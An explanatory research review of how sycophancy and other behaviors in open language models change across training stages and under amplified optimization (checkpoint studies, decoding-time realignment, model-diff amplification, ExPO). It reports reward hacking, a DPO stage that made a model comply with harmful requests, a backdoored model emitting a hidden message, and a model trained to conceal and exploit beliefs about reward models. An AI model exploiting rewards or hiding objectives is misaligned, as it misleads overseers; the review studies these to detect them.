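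Anyone who can sample answers at several doses can track negative controls. Choosing them well is harder, because checking that a trait is unrelated to the reward requires reward scores. An outsider who runs best-of-n with a public reward model has those scores, but someone who studies the saved checkpoints of a commercial model usually doesn't.

Developers already collect much of the necessary data. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misaligned behavior across training steps to investigate how training contributes to them and to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will receive selected training checkpoints, relevant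 training data, records of changes made during training, and computing power for its own tests. That should be enough to measure grader gaps and negative controls on unreleased models. The published terms don't mention repeating a training run with a corrected reward, and they let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence from the reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

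## Open models with released intermediate checkpoints

When developers publish intermediate checkpoints of an open model, outsiders can track a behavior through training. These checkpoints are more useful for finding when the behavior appears than for measuring how it grows with optimization.

### Which families publish what

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the path from a pretrained model to one released model. More than two thirds (504) come from pretraining. The table shows what outside researchers have measured after pretraining in the main model families, with counts from this inventory.

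| Model | Training after pretraining | Checkpoints measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 12, so some fall within a stage |
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | At least one per stage |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 11, so some fall within a stage |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 37, including 23 from within SFT |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only, in five separate runs | 22 across the five runs |
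| SmolLM3 3B | Mid-training, SFT, APO (a relative of DPO), merging | One per stage |
| Apertus v1 8B | SFT, then further training | SFT and the final model |

The Allen Institute for AI makes the Tülu and OLMo models, Hugging Face makes SmolLM3, and a Swiss public project makes Apertus. RL-Zero comes closest to a dose series because its reinforcement learning starts directly from the pretrained model. However, its 22 checkpoints are spread over five runs, which leaves only four or five per run.

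The order of the checkpoints can also be misleading. SmolLM3's final model is a weighted average of the preference-trained model and a separate long-context model, so it isn't simply the preference-trained model with more optimization. OLMo 3 Instruct is fine-tuned from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the two models share part of their training.

### Why a stage is not a dose

SFT has no reward, so the dose stays at zero however many examples the model sees. DPO and RLVR then optimize against two different rewards. Plotting a behavior across these three stages therefore doesn't produce a dose-response curve.

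The stages also differ in size. Yang and colleagues estimate that SFT shows the model 43 times as many examples as preference training does in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3.

Models can learn different things from the same training stage, depending on which language models wrote the training answers and how the preferred answers were chosen. For OLMo 2's DPO stage, the developers sampled answers from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. For nearly half of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs, they skipped the grading and used an answer from Qwen3-32B as the preferred one and an answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. The developers call this delta learning, because the trained model learns from the difference between a stronger and a weaker model.

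*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* shows how much this choice matters. Tülu 3's original DPO stage slightly reduced how often the model dropped a correct answer when a user challenged it. When the researchers reran DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, but with pairs written by the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. A chart of training stages would show both runs as the same step from SFT to DPO.

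### Sycophancy at the end of each stage

Yang and colleagues compared the training stages of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks. In SycEval, the user pushes a specific wrong answer to a mathematical or medical question, backed by anything from a bare assertion to an invented citation. The score is the share of these interactions in which the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The second benchmark uses multiple-choice opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. Its score is how often the model sides with the user's stated view, so 50% is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating the user or accepting a questionable premise.

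Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's scores rose slightly on all three benchmarks, and Tülu 3's opinion score also rose. SmolLM3's scores fell or stayed the same.

The paper's headline figure, that SFT checkpoints already have at least 92% of the preference-trained score, makes the later stages look less important than they were. It is a ratio of raw scores, but a score of zero doesn't mean zero sycophancy on either scale. Tülu 3 agreed with the user on 84.8% of opinion questions after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, which gives the 92%. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, the SFT checkpoint's score was 83% of the DPO checkpoint's. Measured from the pretrained model's 72.1%, SFT accounted for 64% of the rise and DPO for the other 36%. In OLMo 3, the opinion score rose 21.9 points between the pretrained and final models,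 and SFT accounted for only 8.0 of them.

SycEval supports the paper's conclusion better. All three pretrained models abandoned correct answers more often than their SFT versions did, so preference training can't be the original source of that behavior.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, checked that adding it changed the model's behavior, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. Since SFT also involves far more examples, they concluded that it exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does.

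This reasoning suits SFT, which trains the model to imitate example answers, better than DPO, which trains it on the difference between two answers. A preference dataset with a low average score can still teach sycophancy if the preferred answers score higher than the rejected ones, as they did in all three families. The analysis also couldn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data released for those stages includes prompts and rewards but no answers to score. The excluded stages include RLVR, where OLMo 3 had its largest rise in opinion sycophancy, 11.7 points.

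Sycophancy that a model learns by imitation during SFT may still have originated in reward exploitation by an earlier model. Much of the SFT data comes from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. A student could copy a habit that its teacher acquired from a flawed reward, and the student's dose-response curve would not reveal this.

### Influence and firmness

A training stage can make a model change its answers less often without making it less responsive to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates these two effects with multiple-choice questions. It measures firmness by the gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this gap. The suggested answer can replace the model's own only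 if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the answer a user will suggest 10%. The gap in log probability is ln 8, or about 2.1, so a suggestion that shifts the gap by 2.5 changes the model's answer. After more training, the model might give its own answer 98% and the other 0.5%, a gap of 5.3, and the same shift would no longer change the answer. The rate of changed answers would fall to zero, although the suggestion shifts the gap by as much as before.

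The study tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B at every stage, on four datasets. A claim in the prompt already swayed every pretrained model, and a professor's claim swayed each one more than a claim from an unreliable source did. Post-training changed the size of these effects and made the models harder to sway.

The result was different in conversation, when the user objected to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its pretrained model did, even on questions where the two were about equally firm. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones, which looks more like obeying the user than reconsidering the answer.

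For a dose-response test, the push is therefore a better measure than the rate of changed answers, at least when the user names an alternative. If the user objects without naming one, the push can't be calculated, and the investigator has to compare questions of equal firmness instead.

### What 741 checkpoints add

Huang and Cai controlled for the assistant's first verdict by writing it themselves. In one of their 240 moral accounts, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The assistant's first verdict is "wrong" in one version of the conversation and "acceptable" in another. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without naming the alternative, or makes a neutral remark, and the assistant gives a second verdict.

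Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons the first verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark. The neutral remark is a useful negative control because at the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after one. Using the raw rate under pressure would have meant counting much of this instability as sycophancy.

In most lineages, capitulation appeared before post-training, but at different stages. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when the developers added data containing instructions. The K2-Horizon models already capitulated at their first public checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B capitulated little until supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the effect rose from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of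 11 points between the pretrained and final models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

This seems to contradict the finding that pretrained models mostly stand by their answers. The type of pressure explains part of the difference, since an opposing opinion, unlike a bare objection, includes the other verdict. Where the first answer came from probably matters too. A pretrained model may easily abandon a verdict that the researchers wrote for it but keep an answer it would have chosen itself.

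The clearer pattern in this study is that SFT and DPO checkpoints generally predicted which questions the final model would yield on better than pretrained models did. Huang and Cai measured how far pressure shifted a model's second verdict on each question. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's shifts predicted the final model's, beyond what its responses without pressure could predict. A score of 0 means the earlier results added nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. The median score for pretrained models was 0.03. SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and DPO checkpoints across a wider set of models scored between 0.78 and 0.97.

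Models with the same pretraining can end up with different weaknesses. Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the Meta model's only from 49% to 60%.

A flat average can hide opposite changes on different questions, as with the prompts that Shapira and colleagues split. The investigator can plot groups of questions separately, but choosing the groups from the same final results would bias the comparison, because questions on which the final model yields most will tend to show a rise toward the final checkpoint, whatever the cause.

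The RL-Zero runs suggest that reinforcement learning alone can leave much of the original pattern unchanged. The pretrained model's results predicted those of the mathematics run with a score of 0.94 and those of the instruction-following run with a score of 0.33. These scores depend heavily on the prompt format, and fell to 0.76 and 0.05 with the model's chat template.

OLMo 3 Think comes closest to a dense series of checkpoints within one post-training stage. Over 23 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints, the final model's pattern of yielding emerged gradually, reaching half its step-43,000 level at about step 19,000. SFT uses no reward, so imitation can also produce a smoothly rising curve.

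### The conflict over OLMo 3 7B

The studies' results differ most on how much DPO changed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model. The first row of the table comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, and the other three come from Yang and colleagues.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a challenge that names no alternative | 12% | 32% | About the same |
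| Moves from a correct to a wrong answer under SycEval pressure | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy in advice (ELEPHANT) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The measures start from very different levels, so comparing their changes in percentage points is misleading. DPO multiplied the odds of answer-dropping by about 3.5, but the odds of the other three behaviors by only 1.15 to 1.4. RLVR then multiplied the odds of agreement with opinions by about 3.2. A lack of room to rise doesn't explain the conflict, because the SycEval score would have reached about 84% if DPO had affected it as strongly as it affected answer-dropping.

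SycEval's design explains more of it. In half of its interactions, the user supplies a wrong answer before the model has answered. These interactions measure deference to a claim in the prompt, which *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found in every pretrained model. In the other half, the user responds to the model's answer by naming a wrong one, and often argues for it. The first study in the table also tried challenges that named a wrong answer, and every model yielded to them more often than to the original challenges. Pooling all these interactions could hide a change in how the model responds to doubt alone.

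The two tests also select questions differently. The answer-dropping test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. SycEval scores whichever questions each checkpoint gets right, so the set can change between stages.

Some of the 11 challenges in the answer-dropping test are orders, such as "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." A model might obey these because it has become better at following instructions, which developers want. Reporting the results at each stage separately for orders and for questions like "Are you sure?" would show how much of the rise comes from obedience.

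Huang and Cai's results also depend on the subject. Post-training made OLMo 3 Instruct capitulate less on moral accounts, but on factual claims it increased the effect of an opposing opinion from 39 to 50 percentage points. Whether post-training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic therefore depends on the test. DPO made it more likely to drop correct answers under challenge, and RLVR made it more likely to endorse users' opinions.

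Neither rise shows that a reward was flawed. Nobody has identified which part of RLVR caused the rise involving opinions. Further experiments on the dropped answers point to an unusual cause.

### How neutral pairs can pass on sycophancy

OLMo 3's preference data contain almost no examples of the behavior that DPO increased. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one exchange, and a search found 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact. In those 11, both answers comply with the user. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Based on their text, the preference pairs should discourage sycophancy if they affect it at all.

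The cause seems to be the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the model behind the preferred answers writes answer y, and p_R(y) the probability that the other model does. If each pair contains one answer from each model, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

The reward r measures how typical an answer is of Qwen3-32B rather than Qwen3-0.6B, because under the Bradley-Terry rule the difference in r between two answers is the log odds that the first came from the preferred model, Qwen3-32B. The reward is therefore higher for anything the larger model does more often, such as reasoning better, using a particular tone or giving in to a challenge. Qwen3-32B drops correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

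Very few of the training prompts contain a challenge, so learning to give ordinary answers like the larger model's apparently carries over to conversations the data don't cover.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested the effect of the preference labels by reversing them. Training on pairs of answers from two Qwen models, with the larger model's answers marked as preferred, raised the rate of dropped answers from 12% to 35%. When the smaller model's answers were marked as preferred instead, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were identical, so the topics and the number of pairs can't explain the difference. The team also trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

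These results don't prove that sycophancy itself passed from teacher to student. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so two teachers with very different rates of sycophancy usually differ in ability too. Reversing the labels also reverses every other difference between the two Qwen models. Two equally capable teachers with different rates of sycophancy would give a cleaner test.

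The contrast between preferred and rejected answers seems to matter. Plain SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that use both answers produced at least as much as DPO. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an internal probe ranked as most responsible did not reduce the behavior. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* kept the same pairs but changed the training objective to penalize the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when it preferred one answer to another. This reduced sycophancy.

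The researchers also varied the dose within DPO by training separate students on increasing numbers of randomly chosen preference pairs from the two Qwen models. Sycophancy rose with the number of pairs, and its curve was similar to the one for how well the students learned the preferences. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint.

No rater compared these answers, and the text of the preferred ones was no more agreeable, but an investigator who saw only this curve would probably conclude that raters had rewarded agreement. Sycophancy was an unrewarded side effect of the training. The remedy would be to choose teachers with similar rates of sycophancy or to draw answers from a large pool of models.

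### Changes in style, and one traceable exploit

OLMo 2's DPO stage also changed how the model writes. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter model before and after this stage. On 500 prompts from real users, the average number of bold markers per reply rose from about 1.1 to 6.1. Replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. In response to "hello", the SFT model offered help in one sentence, while the DPO model also invited the user to ask about specific topics.

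They found these changes without deciding in advance what to look for. They computed the difference in internal activity between the new and old replies to each test prompt, and between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. They then matched the two sets of differences to group each change in behavior with the training pairs that push in the same direction. One group linked the new bold headings to preferred answers that used bold text. This suggests that the labels favored the formatting, or something that came with it, but it isn't evidence that the formatting made answers worse.

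The same method revealed a more harmful change. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, whereas the SFT model almost never did. In some of the matching pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Retraining from the SFT checkpoint without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the behavior by 63%, and retraining with the labels of those pairs swapped reduced it by 78%.

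Xiao and Aranguri also measured this behavior at checkpoints within the DPO stage and found a gradual rise, although on only ten prompts. This is a much stronger case for exploitation than OLMo 3's sycophancy, mainly because the suspect labels favored something clearly harmful and correcting them removed most of the behavior. The rise within a single stage also supports the diagnosis, but less than the other two findings do.

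Word choice is harder to trace because the available comparison covers several training stages. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the pretrained and final versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued 9,853 abstracts of scientific papers. The final version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often and "underscore" about 29 times as often. The first figure is imprecise because the pretrained model used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The final version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, and fine-tuning examples can introduce stock phrases, as they did in Tülu 3.

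Juzek and Ward tested whether human feedback could be responsible by showing people pairs of abstracts written from the same keywords, one with many of the overused words and one with few. Across 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. In the idealized model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. Multiplying a word's odds by 84 with a gap that small would take an optimization strength of about 46, nearly twice the standard setting in the experiments on answer length by Singhal and colleagues. The gap is also for whole abstracts with many such words, so the gap for any one word is probably smaller. Unless Meta's raters had a stronger preference for these words, their preferences probably explain only part of the rise.

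### The release that would allow a real curve

A developer could make a proper dose-response test possible by publishing many checkpoints from one training stage. For a DPO stage like OLMo 3's, saving the model after 1,000 pairs and at every doubling up to 256,000 would give nine doses. Reinforcement learning needs more closely spaced checkpoints to catch brief reversals like the one Wu and Tang observed. The developer should also publish the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate usually falls toward the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished run on less data.

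Investigators also need access to the reward. For DPO, they can already calculate the implied reward of any answer from the model's weights before and after DPO training. For reinforcement learning, they need the reward model or the grading programs, including the instructions given to any language model judge. They could then score flattering and candid answers to the same prompts and predict the direction of the curve before measuring it.

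The third requirement is repeated runs with different random seeds. Huang and Cai's margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so we can't tell from them whether a second run of the same recipe would give in on the same questions. Three to five runs would give a first estimate of the variation between runs. A further run with corrected labels or a repaired grader would provide a matched comparison, which a rising curve alone lacks.

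Outsiders can produce some intermediate checkpoints themselves. Xiao and Aranguri retrained OLMo 2 7B from its SFT checkpoint with the published pairs, and other teams have done the same with OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They could save checkpoints during training and repeat the runs with new seeds. Reproducing a full reinforcement learning stage is more expensive, so the developer's own checkpoints matter most for that stage. An investigator with only two checkpoints can extrapolate from their weights, but this doesn't recover the path training took.

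## Adding optimization to a released model from outside

An outsider can add optimization to a released model in two ways. With the weights of both the final model and its starting model, they can exaggerate the difference between the two. If they can only collect the final model's answers, they can run best-of-n with a public reward model.

### Decoding-time realignment

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to imitate training at a different KL penalty without training again. They start from the exponential reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues also use. Let π₀ be the reference policy and π_s the aligned model, meaning the policy after training at strength s. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

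s·r(y) = ln(π_s(y)/π₀(y)) + ln Z(s)

The two models together therefore determine the reward, apart from its scale and a constant. To find the policy at λ times the original strength, multiply this expression by λ and put it back into the formula:

π_λs(y) = π₀(y) × (π_s(y)/π₀(y))^λ / constant

The reward no longer appears in the expression, so an outsider doesn't need to know it. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference policy, λ = 1 gives the aligned model, and λ = 2 gives the policy that training with half the KL penalty would have produced.

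Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers and 40% of the aligned model's answers flatter the user. The odds of flattery rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. If training favored all flattering answers equally, the odds at any λ are 0.25 × 2.67^λ, which gives the middle column below. The last column assumes that training favored only a skillful kind of flattery, which makes up a tenth of the reference policy's flattering answers.

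| λ | All flattery favored equally | Only skillful flattery favored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 89% |
| 3 | 83% | 99% |

Both columns match the two real models at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and differ from each other at every other λ. The two real models determine the whole curve in the middle column, so a flattery measurement at λ = 2 that matches this column adds no evidence about what caused the flattery. A departure from the column does add evidence, because it shows that training favored some kinds of flattery more than others.

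Sampling from the exact formula isn't feasible for a large model, so Liu, Guo and colleagues apply the rule to one token at a time. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Realignment replaces them with

λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits

and draws the next token from the result. This requires running both models at every step, which doubles the time and memory.

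The token-by-token version can differ from the exact one. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with A and half with B. Training makes one in ten of the A answers 11 times as likely relative to all the other answers, so the aligned model opens with A two thirds of the time. At twice the strength, the exact formula gives 93%, but the token-by-token version gives 80%, because it averages the increase in likelihood over all the A answers before squaring it, while the exact formula squares the increase for each answer first.

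### Agreement with retrained models

Liu, Guo and colleagues checked the method against models they retrained at the matching penalties. In the simplest test, a small model summarized news articles and lost a point whenever its summary fell outside a set range of lengths. As λ rose, the realigned and retrained models both earned more reward, and their summaries had similar distributions of length. Both models' summaries also got worse, according to Google's PaLM 2. Realignment therefore reproduced over-optimization in a case where the experimenters knew exactly what was wrong with the reward.

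They also trained a larger model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons, and varied λ from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 generally judged the realigned and retrained models similarly, even above λ = 1. At small λ, the two kinds of model also gave the higher probability to the summary people had preferred about equally often, but the difference grew with λ. Values of λ between 0 and 1 are safer because they lie between two real models.

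At high values of λ, the text breaks down. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the open chat model Zephyr 7B gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but it ran words together and capitalized them at random. In another experiment, the team had trained PaLM 2 to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding new claims. Raising λ to 2 reduced the added claims. At λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

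Liu, Guo and colleagues interpret the copying as reward hacking, which is plausible because a copy adds no claims. The stray characters are more likely a fault of the method. Comparison with a model retrained at the same strength would show whether the method also caused the copying, but the paper doesn't report such a model for this task.

Large values of λ can produce nonsense because they amplify small errors in the probabilities of very rare tokens, which training had little reason to correct. Suppose the reference policy gives an unsuitable token a probability of one in a million and the aligned model gives it one in 100,000, while the sensible tokens are about equally likely under both. The tenfold difference has no visible effect at λ = 1, but the unsuitable token appears about 9% of the time at λ = 5 and about half the time at λ = 6. Once a strange token appears, both models have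 to continue from text unlike anything in their training.

The derivation also assumes that training ended near the penalized optimum. If the developer stopped early, or used no KL penalty as many now do for reasoning models, λ has no known s to multiply. The procedure still produces fluent text at moderate λ, so an investigator can't tell from the answers that the assumption has failed.

### Amplifying rare behaviors

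Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes almost the same procedure for a different purpose. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to find harmful behaviors too rare for ordinary testing. Its formula is

amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after − logits before)

Collecting the terms gives (1 + α) × logits after − α × logits before, which is token-by-token realignment with λ = 1 + α. The table shows Goodfire's main results.

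| Model | λ | Behavior | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1.3 | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its RLVR stage | 21 | Complying with one harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted trigger phrase | 2 | Producing its hidden message without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

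The OLMo 2 result comes closest to a dose-response test. The model never complied before RLVR but complied in 1 of 100 answers by the end. Amplification revealed the change 5% of the way through the run, when ordinary sampling still detected no change. It predicted the direction of the change better than its size. If the logits had moved at a constant rate, λ = 21 at that point would correspond to roughly one full run, but the amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one.

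The first row is even harder to interpret as a dose. If training had favored all harmful answers equally, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 at λ = 1.3 would mean that the original model gave such answers less than once in a trillion attempts. More likely, training strongly favored a few kinds of harmful answer. The sampling settings may also have contributed. They discarded the least likely tokens at each step, and a small change in the logits can bring a discarded token back. Goodfire warns that amplified rates overestimate how common a behavior is and recommends the method only for detection.

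Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to estimate a model's ordinary failure rate from the amplified one. The fine-tuning they study makes a failure rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, which corresponds to a negative λ. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test.

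At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. For each failed answer, the method calculates how fast the answer's log probability changes with λ, using token probabilities the two models have already produced. The average over the failures is the slope of the log failure rate, and extending a straight line with that slope back to the ordinary models gives an estimate of their failure rate. The full method also reweights the same failures to get a second estimate. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates fell within a factor of three of rates the team had measured directly.

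The straight line was observed and does not follow from the formula, and it fails once most answers show the behavior. Reichherzer and colleagues also note that one unit of amplification means something different for every pair of models. When they plotted the failure curves of six fine-tuned versions of one model against KL divergence instead, the curves roughly lined up. Investigators comparing amplified models should therefore report KL divergence alongside λ.

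### Extrapolating the weights

The same idea also works on the weights. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExPO, which takes the change in every weight between the SFT model and the final model, multiplies it by α, and adds it to the final model. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. For small changes, ExPO should behave much like realignment, because the logits then change almost in proportion to the weights. Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried combining weights and found that it performed worse than combining logits.

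Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to 12 open chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose an α between 0.1 and 0.5 based on how highly a public reward model scored the answers. All 12 improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations. Average scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, although one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 67.3% to 59.6% on grade-school math.

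Some of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4's bias toward long answers. InternLM2 20B had the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, 10.1 percentage points, but its gain fell to 2.4 points after the benchmark's correction for length. The correction made less difference for other models.

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues measured answer length in copies of one SFT model trained by DPO on different shares of the same preference data. Preferred answers in that data averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. For the copy trained on 40% of the data, even a small α made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate had a similar effect. They conclude that extrapolation amplifies spurious features such as length along with the features people actually prefer. Length is a plausible exploit, and here it rose with α without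 further training, though the public reward model's score is the only measure of whether the extra length helped.

Extrapolating a model also differs from training it for longer. The copy trained on 20% of the data won 21.3% of length-corrected comparisons after extrapolation, while the copy trained on all of the data won 17.3% without it. The best α was 25 for the copy trained on 5% of the data and 0.3 for the fully trained one, so α isn't comparable across models.

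### What the amplified difference contains

A pair of models has an implied reward, ln(π_s(y)/π₀(y)), even if the training between them used no reward. As λ increases, each trait changes according to its covariance with that implied reward. Copied habits therefore grow with λ if the model learned them between the two checkpoints, and so do intended traits.

The choice of reference determines how much copying the difference includes. The table below applies the simple odds rule to three made-up traits, using either the pretrained (base) model or the SFT model as the reference.

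| Trait | Base | SFT | Final | λ = 2 from base | λ = 2 from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase copied during SFT | 5% | 20% | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Flattery that the reward overvalues | 5% | 20% | 40% | 89% | 64% |
| Drug warnings that the reward rightly favors | 5% | 20% | 40% | 89% | 64% |

The stock phrase looks like an exploit when the base model is the reference. Using the SFT model as the reference avoids this error, but with any reference, the investigator still needs a measure of gold reward to distinguish the flattery from the warnings.

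ExPO's results also support using the SFT model as the reference. Extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version lowered reward scores, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to SFT not optimizing for human preferences. Extrapolating between two separately trained chat models didn't help either, so the final model should be trained directly from the reference. This requirement excludes many popular models because their developers don't publish an SFT checkpoint.

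Even when the reference is the SFT checkpoint, the difference includes some copied traits, because preference data also contain other models' writing. Twenty models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's DPO data, and Xiao and Aranguri found that removing the answers from the worst four reduced the final model's compliance with harmful requests by 84%. Amplifying the difference between OLMo 2's SFT and DPO checkpoints would therefore also amplify traits copied from those four models.

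Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the effects of varying α from −1, which reproduces the older Claude Sonnet 4, to 1, which exaggerates the differences between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model was blunter, and sometimes answered a factual mistake with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to its efforts to reduce sycophancy and suggests that such measures could lead to rudeness if taken too far. In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, the amplified model also stated more often that it was being tested. Anthropic didn't present this as a training goal, so amplification increased both a deliberate change and an apparently accidental one.

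### Best-of-n with a substitute reward model

An investigator who sees only a model's answers can't calculate any of these differences, but can run best-of-n with a public reward model. The series starts from the released model, so each increase in n adds to whatever optimization the developer already applied.

The curve depends on how the public reward model ranks the answers. The developer's reward affects it only indirectly, by having shaped the answers being ranked. If flattery rises with n, the public reward model ranks the flattering answers higher, and it would do so even if the developer had trained against flattery.

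Such a rise is also likely whatever the developer did. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models. Selection could therefore favor flattery merely because flattering answers resemble a language model's style that the reward model scores highly.

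A flat or falling curve doesn't rule out a flaw in the developer's reward either. UltraRM and Starling-RM moved the same chat model's flattery in opposite directions, so the result may depend on which reward model the investigator downloads. The developer's training may also have raised flattery so close to its maximum that selection can add very little.

The method is more informative when the investigator has a reason to think the substitute reward is similar to the developer's, for example because the developer has said which preference data it used. If several reward models trained on different data shared the bias, that would show the bias is common and make it somewhat more likely that the developer's reward has it too. If the developer has released the actual reward model, the investigator can use it to test the suspected cause directly.

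### Tracing a suspected exploit

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used any of these tools to trace a suspected exploit in a released model to the reward that produced it. Goodfire found a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 1B that grew during reinforcement learning, but didn't investigate whether the reward favored it. The request in that experiment included a 50-word limit, similar to the harmless instructions in the OLMo 2 7B case. Xiao and Aranguri traced the 7B case with probes and retraining, not by adding optimization.

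In the nearest case, researchers trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favor chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. Anthropic reports that a model of this kind exploits the supposed biases and that simple tests of its answers failed to uncover its objective.

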